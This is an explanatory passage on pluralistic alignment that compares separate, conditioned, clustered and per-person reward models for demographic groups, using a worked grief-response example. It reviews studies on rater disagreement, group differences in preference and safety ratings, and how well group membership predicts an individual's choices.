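| Form | What the developer trains | What the system needs when a user writes |
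|---|---|---|
| Separate language models | A model or adapter for each group | The user's group |
| Separate reward models with a shared language model | A reward model for each group | The user's group and several drafts to score |
| One conditioned model | One model, with labels in the training prompts | The user's group, as a label |
| Persona prompt | Nothing | The user's group, as a label |

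### When the system has to guess

The message "I'm struggling with a loss" doesn't indicate the user's religion, so the system has to guess it. If it guesses wrong with probability $e$, a user in the invented example gets an average value of $10(1-e)$. This is higher than the mixed response's value of 8 only if the system is wrong less than 20% of the time.

The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose the system treats everyone as non-religious unless they have mentioned their faith before, and so recognises 60% of religious users. Non-religious users still get 10, but religious users average 6 and bear the whole loss from the errors. The population average is 7.8, slightly worse than giving everyone the mixed response.

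Sending the faith-based response to the religious users the system recognises and the mixed response to everyone else would fix this. Religious users would then get an average of 9.2 and non-religious users would get 8. Separate training therefore still needs a good shared model for users whose group is unknown.

People also belong to many groups at once. Splitting users by two political groups, two genders, and three categories each of education, income and marital status gives 13 groups but 108 combinations. The developer must choose which attribute determines the answer, merge several group models, or train on combinations that may have very few raters.

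### A label compared with training

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompts with a separate adapter for each of those 13 groups, using four models with three to eight billion parameters. The data came from Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion. A language model rewrote each survey question as a user message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, the preferred reply argued for that group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for a different one.

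The persona prompt was one line naming the group. The adapters learned from 13,500 to 28,170 pairs of replies per group. One set used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred replies, and the other used direct preference optimisation. The researchers then tested the models on new questions. The table shows how often a model favoured its own group's answer or another group's on questions where the groups' most common answers differed.

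| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The label alone barely changed the answers. Zhao and colleagues treat this result as a minimum, since one line of text carries far less information than thousands of preference pairs. They did not test a model trained with labels in its prompts, so their results don't show whether a single model trained that way could match separate adapters.

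Direct preference optimisation, run separately for each group, improved the match for every group but widened the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups on every attribute. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. The original models matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap even though both groups had the same number of training pairs. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much, and overtook them.

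The adapters also changed how readily models agreed with users on unrelated questions, and the changes differed between groups. A developer who checks only how well each adapter matches its group's opinions would miss these changes.

These results measure agreement with the most common survey answer. As in the country experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the training pairs leave out everyone who chose a less common answer. A close match also does not show that members of the group would like the replies, since a Republican user may agree with an argument about taxes and still not want a chatbot to make it.

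### Ratings from Americans and Germans

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on people's ratings of written replies. They recruited 1,095 participants through Prolific, almost all living in the US or Germany. Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

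These raters all judged replies from the same pool of 1,761, written in response to prompts about gender, whereas PRISM's participants chose their own topics. The researchers generated the replies with a model that had no safety filtering, and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a supporter of equality. The pool therefore contained offensive replies and a deliberate range of outlooks.

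Participants rated each quality on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A regression estimated the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant. Its results are changes in odds, so the last column of the table converts them into percentages, assuming half of the comparison group would agree.

| Raters and comparison group | Quality | Change in odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing, if 50% of comparison group agree |
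|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Black raters, compared with white raters | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black raters, compared with white raters | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
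| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, but the regression results list that figure under sensitivity. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Attributes that affected ratings of one quality often did not affect ratings of another. For example, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

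### Models trained on each group's ratings

In their first training experiment, Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated the training on seven open models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

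GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the results. It gave each reply a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and marked it as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

- Liberal minus conservative ratings: 0.049 higher on emotional awareness.
- White minus Black ratings: 0.046 higher on emotional awareness.
- Female minus male ratings: 0.035 lower on toxicity.

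The first figure means the judge marked about five more replies per 100 as emotionally aware when the model was trained on liberals' ratings. All three differences were statistically significant. Training on a group's ratings for one quality did not significantly affect the difference between groups in the other.

In a later experiment, a model trained on everyone's toxicity ratings scored 0.242 lower than the untrained model. The difference between learning from women and learning from men was about a seventh of that training effect.

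Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. More generous rating alone cannot explain this, because direct preference optimisation uses only which of two replies a rater scored higher, and adding a point to every rating would not change that. The groups may have ranked the replies differently, and the judge's standard may have been closer to the white and liberal participants' rankings.

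The result could also be due to chance. The sample included 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven models learned from the same people, so agreement among the models does not show that another 138 people would have produced the same result. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal about toxicity. Agreement within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

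### Would group members prefer their own model?

The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that separate training serves each group better, because the participants never judged the trained models. Ali and colleagues validated the AI judge by having two experts score 50 replies, and found 85% agreement, but those experts may not share the outlook of conservative or Black participants.

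In the invented example, suppose an AI judge rates religious language as slightly less emotionally aware, scoring the secular response 0.8 and the faith-based one 0.6. Training on religious people's ratings, which leads the model to give the faith-based response, then lowers the model's score by 0.2, even though religious people value that response at 10 and the secular one at 0.

A direct test would ask liberals and conservatives to compare replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each reply. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, that would be good evidence for separate training. If both preferred the same model, the developer could give that model to everyone. The published scores are compatible with either result. Zhao and colleagues did not run such a test either. They compared their models with survey answers and did not ask members of the groups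 to judge the replies.

If lower toxicity is better for everyone, whatever men or women prefer, then the model trained on women's ratings would be the better model for men too. A developer who reasons this way is treating ratings as measurements of a shared standard. That is a reason to find the most reliable raters, but not to build a separate model for each group.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

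The other three experiments by Ali and colleagues pooled everyone's ratings and varied the method of turning them into training data. One compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the untrained model, so a more negative number means a bigger reduction.

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | −0.229 |
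| Use the most common rating, breaking ties at random | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the rules also produce different amounts of data. Each reply had about three raters, so keeping every rating gives roughly three times as many labels as majority voting. Raters disagreed on 85% of replies, so the consensus rule discarded most of the data, and its poor result may be due mainly to that loss.

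Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one label per reply, and averaging still did much better. With three raters and five possible ratings, the raters often all choose different ratings. If they answer "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "agree", majority voting picks one of the three at random, while averaging uses them all. This may explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater. With 50 raters per reply, ties would be rare and the gap between averaging and majority voting might be smaller.

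In the experiment on rating scales, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a two-point version. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging or dropping answers after collection, so participants never used them. The result supports using the full five-point ratings when people have already given them.

The last experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. Direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. The "group" in its name is a set of responses to one prompt, not a group of people. Training on toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction smaller.

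All of these comparisons measure success by the AI judge's scores, so they don't show whether the rule that lowers toxicity most also leaves the people who disagreed more satisfied.

### Raters can choose only among the responses they see

Pooled and separate training both depend on the responses that raters compare. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the same message as the invented example, "I'm struggling with a loss". If the original model almost never offers a spiritual reply, raters cannot show that they would prefer one.

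Suppose the original model writes the secular response 98% of the time and the faith-based one 2% of the time. If a developer draws four responses independently, only about 8% of the sets include a faith-based one. In the other 92%, religious raters choose among four secular responses they don't value, perhaps by length or tone. If the faith-based response never appeared, the two groups' reward models could be identical, and separate training would then produce the same secular model for both groups.

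To solve the problem, the developer has to show raters from the neglected group different responses. Adding more of these raters or giving their ratings more weight would not solve it.

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, compared people's choices with the output of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and the US sample was also representative by race.

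Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four replies. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. Most prompts used one of two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

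- Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and openness to social change.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasise autonomy, diversity and participation.

A reply scored 1 if it expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it expressed traditional or survival values. Each person's position on a contrast was the average score of the replies they chose. The models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored those answers against the balanced reply.

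People's positions were spread widely around the middle in every country. In English, all 21 models gave answers that were almost entirely secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two contrasts. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

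The 41% figure is not the share of people whom the models satisfy, because the main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama reply. People picked that reply 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default reply usually gave people a second secular or self-expressive option, which tilted the results. When they put the choices back, people's positions shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

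The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts would have involved the two contrasts, and an American who picked the default reply at the average rate would have had five or six choices left to determine both positions. Positions based on so few choices would vary from person to person even if everyone had the same preferences, so part of the apparent diversity is probably noise.

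A second measurement avoids this problem because it doesn't involve people's positions. The researchers drew four answers at a time from each model and checked which values appeared. On average, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose words more randomly, made the wording more varied, but the values often stayed the same.

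### Training on candidates that are too alike

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could overcome the problem. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and tried to train two Llama models, with eight and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values. They used three sets of candidate responses:

- Four responses drawn independently from Llama 3.3.
- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models.
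- Four responses that Llama 3.3 wrote together, after an instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values".

The researchers call the last approach negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. The instruction did not name these values.

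A GPT-4o judge, rather than PRISM's participants, picked the response closest to the target value. The same judge then compared each trained model with the original. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect. The table shows the results of training the larger model towards traditional values.

| Training method | One model's responses | PRISM's 21 models | Deliberately different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
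| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then group relative policy optimisation | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Using one judge for both jobs suits this question, though it may look circular. The judge applied the same standard throughout, so disagreement among raters cannot explain why training on PRISM's responses did so little. The likely cause is the candidate responses themselves. PRISM's ratings may still be useful, since its participants may have disagreed about many things besides these two contrasts.

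Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that the four methods fail on ordinary candidates. The smaller model reached a 65% win rate for survival values with PRISM's responses, and 68% for self-expression values with responses from one model. Deliberately different candidates still gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. The exception was the smaller model prompted with examples of survival values, which had a higher win rate with PRISM's responses.

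Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the remedy is narrower than the evidence for the problem. Standard candidates hide two major differences in values that varied candidates reveal. This is enough to establish that standard candidates can hide important preferences, but not that varied candidates reveal other differences. What counts as "diverse values" also depends on Llama 3.3, and the replies it generates to represent religious views may strike religious people as caricatures.

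Varied candidates can also weaken the guarantee that Oko and colleagues proved for pooled training, because they widen the mismatch between what raters compare and what the original model writes. If 15% of sets of four contain a traditional answer, about 4% of the model's answers are traditional. If varying the candidates raises that share to one in four, traditional answers are about six times as common in the comparisons as in the model's own output. That is a mismatch of only about 1.8 on their logarithmic measure, so the guarantee may weaken only modestly for these answers. It could weaken much more for a reply the model would almost never write.

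### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. A data-labelling company hired these raters, who were separate from the YouGov participants, in 2025 and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. The raters chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three were deliberately different and one was Llama's default. In later turns, all four were deliberately different.

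About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives researchers more evidence about each person. At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about identical responses. Raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues wanted raters who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but recruitment again fell short. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so the dataset may miss the preferences of people who don't speak it.

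The researchers therefore selected 2,215 raters so that the group's mix of age, gender and ethnicity was close to the target shares. Most categories are within five percentage points of their targets, but the shares of people over 55 in France and Italy are further off. The sample is not matched on education, and the researchers warn against treating it as fully representative.

The YouGov survey, which did match education, also gives a reason to doubt that a developer should separate these ratings by country. People's positions on the two contrasts varied widely within each country, but the distributions looked similar across the five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion. For a request such as a wedding toast, five national models might give very similar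 replies, and each would still have to serve people who wanted quite different ones.

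## How well group membership predicts a person's preferences

Members of real groups differ more than those in the invented example, where every religious person wants the faith-based response and every non-religious person wants the secular one. In the US–German study by Ali and colleagues, members of the same group agreed only moderately about toxicity, and PRISM's participants preferred different answers even when they asked matching questions. A model trained on one group's ratings can therefore serve many of that group's members badly, even if the developer knows every user's religion.

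### When religious users disagree with each other

Suppose only a share $q$ of religious users value the faith-based response at 10 and the secular one at 0. The rest have the opposite values, perhaps because they don't want to hear about God from a chatbot. Everyone still values the mixed response at 8. If the system gives the faith-based response to all religious users, they get an average value of $10q$, which beats the mixed response only when $q$ is above 0.8.

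With comparisons, the threshold is $q = 0.5$ instead. Within the religious group's own ratings, the faith-based response has $2q$ expected wins, the mixed one has 1 and the secular one has $2(1-q)$, so the faith-based response ranks first when $q$ is above that threshold.

| Religious users who want the faith-based response | Expected wins (faith-based, mixed, secular) | Winner | Winner's average value | Mixed response's average value |
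|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | Secular | 5.5 | 8 |
| 65% | 1.3, 1.0, 0.7 | Faith-based | 6.5 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | Faith-based | 9 | 8 |

When between 50% and 80% of religious users prefer the faith-based response, separate training gives the group a response that is worth less to them, on average, than the shared mixed one. Reinforcement learning makes this worse. At 65%, the fitted score of the faith-based response is only 0.42 above that of the mixed one, but with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives each of three responses equally often, the group's model writes the faith-based response 98% of the time. The other 35% of religious users are then outvoted within their own group, as religious raters were in the original pool.

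Errors in identifying users' religion add to errors in predicting what religious users want. Suppose 85% of religious users want the faith-based response, but the system recognises only 90% of religious users and gives the rest the secular response. The average value to religious users is then 7.8, though either problem alone would have been tolerable.

### Average differences and individual predictions

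The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's characteristics from their group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, illustrate it with earlier research on toxicity ratings. White raters may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that does not mean every white rater is.

A difference between group averages can be large and statistically significant without helping to predict any individual's choice. Suppose 40% of religious people and 20% of non-religious people prefer a faith-based response to a secular one. With 1,000 raters from each group, that difference would be ten times its standard error. But most people in both groups prefer the secular response, so that is the best guess for any individual, whether or not the developer knows if they are religious.

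Variance explained is a common measure of how much a group label tells us. For two groups and a yes-or-no preference it is

$$R^2 = \frac{s(1-s)(p_1-p_2)^2}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $s$ is the first group's share of the population, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares with the preference in each group, and $\bar{p}$ is the share in the whole population. With 55% of people religious, the 20-point difference explains 4.6% of the variance. Individual variation accounts for the other 95%.

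Group membership predicts preferences better when the differences between groups are larger. If 65% of religious people and 10% of non-religious people want the faith-based response, religion explains 31% of the variance, and guessing from it is right for 76% of people, compared with 60% without it. The developer could then give non-religious users the secular response, worth 9 to them on average, and religious users the mixed one, worth 8. Groups can therefore be useful despite the fallacy, but how much a label predicts has to be measured from data, and a statistically significant difference doesn't measure it.

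### How much attributes explain in safety ratings

Researchers can most easily separate differences between groups from differences within them when many people rate the same text. In DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety, 60 to 104 people rated each conversation. The conversations show people trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people from the US and India.

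In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. 16 of 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 White raters (36%). A guess based on race would be right for 32 of the 48 raters, while a guess that everyone would call it unsafe would be right for 25. The guess based on race is better but still wrong for a third of the raters, even though Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a racial divide.

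They fitted multilevel models to all the ratings. A multilevel model gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline, so that one very strict rater or one very offensive conversation does not pass for a demographic effect:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \text{overall level} + \text{rater}_i + \text{conversation}_j + \text{attributes}_i + \text{error}$$

With only the rater and conversation terms, the model explained 58.8% of the variance. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The rise is small partly because a rater's baseline already accounts for everything constant about that rater, including any effect of ethnicity or age. Still, it means that demographic attributes add little once the developer has many ratings from the person.

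For someone who has given no ratings, the more relevant figure is the 28.1% explained by the attributes and phase without the rater and conversation terms. This figure overstates the role of demographics because it also includes phase, which Homan and colleagues found was associated with the largest differences in ratings. The third phase used new conversations, and most of the raters changed between phases.

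Some effects appeared only for combinations of attributes. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. An analysis of women as a single group would have averaged these opposite tendencies. But letting ethnicity interact with the other variables raised the explained variance only from 28.1% to 29.7%, so most of the variation was still unexplained.

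The subgroup results are also based on few people. The 252 raters included 24 in the study's "Asian" category, which it treats as East Asian, and 10 Indigenous raters. South Asian raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first phase to 11% in the third, but the first phase recruited in both India and the US, and the third only in the US. The models had no term for country, so the two estimates may reflect different populations as well as different conversations.

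A later study recruited raters specifically to compare combined groups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images, with 30 roughly equal groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The researchers reported each difference as the probability that a member of one group gives a higher harm score than a member of another, so 0.5 means no difference:

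- Black raters compared with White raters: 0.57.
- Women compared with men: 0.55.
- Generation Z compared with Generation X: 0.503.

All three differences were statistically significant, but the last would be almost useless for predicting whether a particular 20-year-old finds an image more harmful than a particular 50-year-old does.

Groups defined by more than one trait were sometimes more cohesive. The researchers divided agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, and got 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. Overall agreement in the study was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If Black Generation Z raters agreed with outsiders at that level, their agreement with each other would be about 0.33, which is above average but still far from perfect.

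Rastogi and colleagues nonetheless call demographics a crucial proxy for different viewpoints. This is reasonable for recruiting raters, because a panel with no Black raters would tend to understate the harm in these images. But the small difference between groups gives a developer very little reason to predict that a particular Black user will object to a particular image. The study also concerns images that people had submitted as unsafe, and preferences about ordinary written answers could depend more or less on demographics.

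### Does a group label improve a prediction?

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic group membership helps predict a person's ratings, using 111,780 toxicity ratings of social media comments by 5,002 Americans. Their baseline was a language model with a separate final layer for each rater, which learned that rater's habits. They then added a layer for each demographic group, shared by its members, and tested the model on comments that were not in that rater's training data. A third version had the same extra layers but assigned raters to groups at random, to show whether any improvement came from the demographic information or from the model's larger size.

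The scores below are macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

| Raters | No group layer | Real gender groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |

None of the differences was significant, and the results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar. But the baseline already had about 17 training ratings from each person. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that group attributes can still be useful as a prior, a starting guess about someone whose habits are unknown. They also expect groups to matter more when the comments concern those groups. A reply about God to a bereaved believer is closer to that case than a random social media comment.

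Two studies from 2026 tested how well group membership predicts preferences between chatbot answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation held out of training. Their pooled model used features of the answers, such as length, formatting and refusals, and ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows the results of adding information about the participant or improving the pooled model instead.

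| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add what the person said was important, linked to answer features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add the person's written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add which models the person had liked | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
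| Use a more flexible pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Including demographics made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns in the training participants that did not hold for others. The bigger gain came from a better estimate of what people in general like. A developer who compares a group-specific model with a weak pooled one could easily attribute an improvement to group information when it had nothing to do with it.

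None of the 12 features in the test recorded whether an answer mentioned religion, so this model could not learn directly that religious participants preferred answers that did. Chen and colleagues show that demographics did not help predict how much people value length, relevance or formatting, but they do not rule out strong group differences on a narrower subject.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the original PRISM participants in September 2025, two years after the first study, and had them talk to several models without knowing which was which. Some participants got a model whose prompt listed their demographics. For others, the prompt also included a summary of their preferences that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from their PRISM survey and conversations. Such a summary resembles a value profile, a short written description of a person's values used in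 place of their past ratings.

Participants gave the demographic prompt an average rating of 52 out of 100 and the prompt with the summary 59. The unpersonalised model also averaged about 59, judging from the reported differences, so the demographic prompt did worse than no personalisation and the prompt with the summary did about the same. The prompted models did poorly largely because they wrote shorter answers than the others, and people tended to prefer longer ones. The comparison still doesn't support the idea that a line of demographics is an easy substitute for someone's ratings.

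The same study illustrates the gap between predicting averages and predicting individuals. Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play each participant, based on their demographics and written statements about their values, and to rank the four models from transcripts of that participant's conversations. The simulated participants' overall scores for the models correlated at 0.99 with the real ones, though a high correlation is not hard to get with only four models. GPT-4o picked an individual participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

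Even a person's own answers don't perfectly predict their preferences. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in 69% of trials, although both judgements were about the same conversations. There is a good deal of room to improve on 40%, but no system should be expected to reach 100%.

### Groups inferred from ratings

If declared groups predict preferences poorly, a developer can look for groups in the ratings instead, as MaxMin-RLHF does. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a reward model for each cluster of people with similar preferences. In the running example, religious people who want the secular response would join the non-religious people who want it. Everyone in a cluster would then prefer the same response, and a user in the right cluster would get a response worth 10.

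With few clusters, people who disagree still share a reward model, but with many, each reward model has little data. Clustering also requires enough ratings from each person to tell where they belong, and it can group people who prefer similar wording or length but disagree about something more important.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried clustering on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The software, which was not given these groups, described each rater by the average content and length of the responses they preferred, sorted the raters into three clusters, and fitted a reward model to each.

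Accuracy rose from 46.9% with one pooled reward model to 67.9% with three, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. The pooled model was an easy baseline to beat because it did worse than random guessing. It had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons, which may partly explain its low accuracy. All three groups were the same size, although Gopinadh and colleagues call one a majority and two minorities, so the experiment does not show what happens to a small group.

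In a simulation with three sharply different tastes, the clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Real preferences about grief, politics and formatting would overlap in ways that make the groups harder to separate.

Inferred groups also lack demographic labels. If the reward model for cluster 2 performs badly, the developer cannot tell whether the cluster consists mainly of religious people, older people or people who dislike bullet points. Religious people may also be spread across all the clusters, and the system could then perform well for each cluster overall but badly for them. To check how well the system serves a particular demographic group, the developer still needs to know which ratings came from its members, even if training never uses that information.

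### A reward model for each person

Taking clustering to its limit gives everyone their own reward model. Few people supply enough ratings for this, so Park and colleagues let individuals share traits, much as groups do in SharedRep-RLHF. Person $i$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = \psi(x,y)\cdot\theta_i$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ lists the response's shared traits, and $\theta_i$ holds person $i$'s own weights on them.

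PRISM-X tested a closely related method on real people. Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train one model on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a second that also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The code is a weighted mixture of components shared by all participants, and the software places it before the user's prompt. New users get a generic code until they supply ratings.

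After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the individual version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the prompted version 17.7%. When they rated whole conversations out of 100, the pooled version scored 4.3 points higher than the original model, and the individual version scored 5.8 points higher. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied set of people, and knowing which of them was the user added about 1.5 points.

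People still differ in what they prefer. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight each PRISM participant gives to an answer's length. The average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, on a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings vary. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal, so a pooled model that rewards length serves them badly.

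Individual differences in preferences are hard to measure reliably. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations in half and estimated that person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that this is about what one should expect from a median of six conversations per person, even if the differences are real. Community Alignment would be a better test because it has a longer record of each rater.

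A direct request can predict a person's preferences better than a set of ratings. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their ratings of the general importance of qualities such as creativity or factuality, relative to each other, did not predict this weight. But the researchers' software detected such requests from only 7% of participants and missed many indirect ones.

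A system can also combine group membership with personal information. In the earlier case, 65% of religious users want the faith-based response. If the system asks a question whose answer points to the right response 85% of the time, following the answer gives these users an average value of 8.5. If the system also uses the 65% figure, it can take into account that an answer pointing to the faith-based response is right 91% of the time, while one pointing to the secular response is right only 75% of the time. It then gives the faith-based response in the first case and the mixed response in the second. This raises the average value to 8.7, but nearly all the improvement over 6.5 comes from asking the question.

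With individual models, a developer can still check the results for named groups if they record people's attributes and compare the results afterwards. It is harder to check whether the system predicts any one person's preferences accurately, because a handful of ratings is too few to train a model and then test it reliably. A person who has never rated anything gets the generic model, whatever group they belong to.

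### Reward functions that reproduce the split

Another approach models the disagreement without working out who disagrees. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to one. For any two responses, the set predicts that the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the total weight of the functions that score $y_1$ higher:

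$$\hat{p}(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between this prediction and the true share is at most $\varepsilon$.

Two functions are enough to reproduce the 65–35 split among religious raters on every pair of responses. One, with a weight of 0.65, ranks the faith-based response first, the mixed one second and the secular one last. The other, with a weight of 0.35, reverses the order. A single function that counts only as a vote for one response or the other in each pair predicts a 100–0 split, which gives a squared error of 0.12.

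Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time. They fit the first function to the observed splits among raters. They fit each new one mainly to the comparisons where the current set's predictions are furthest from the actual split, then readjust all the weights. On four datasets with several ratings per comparison, sets of two to four functions predicted splits better than the best possible single function that always picks the majority's choice.

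That comparison treats a single reward model's predictions as all-or-nothing, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 65% chance that one response in a pair is preferred. Outperforming the all-or-nothing version therefore does not show that a set of functions predicts splits better than ordinary probabilities do. The case for the set is that each function represents one coherent ranking, and a developer can train a language model on each.

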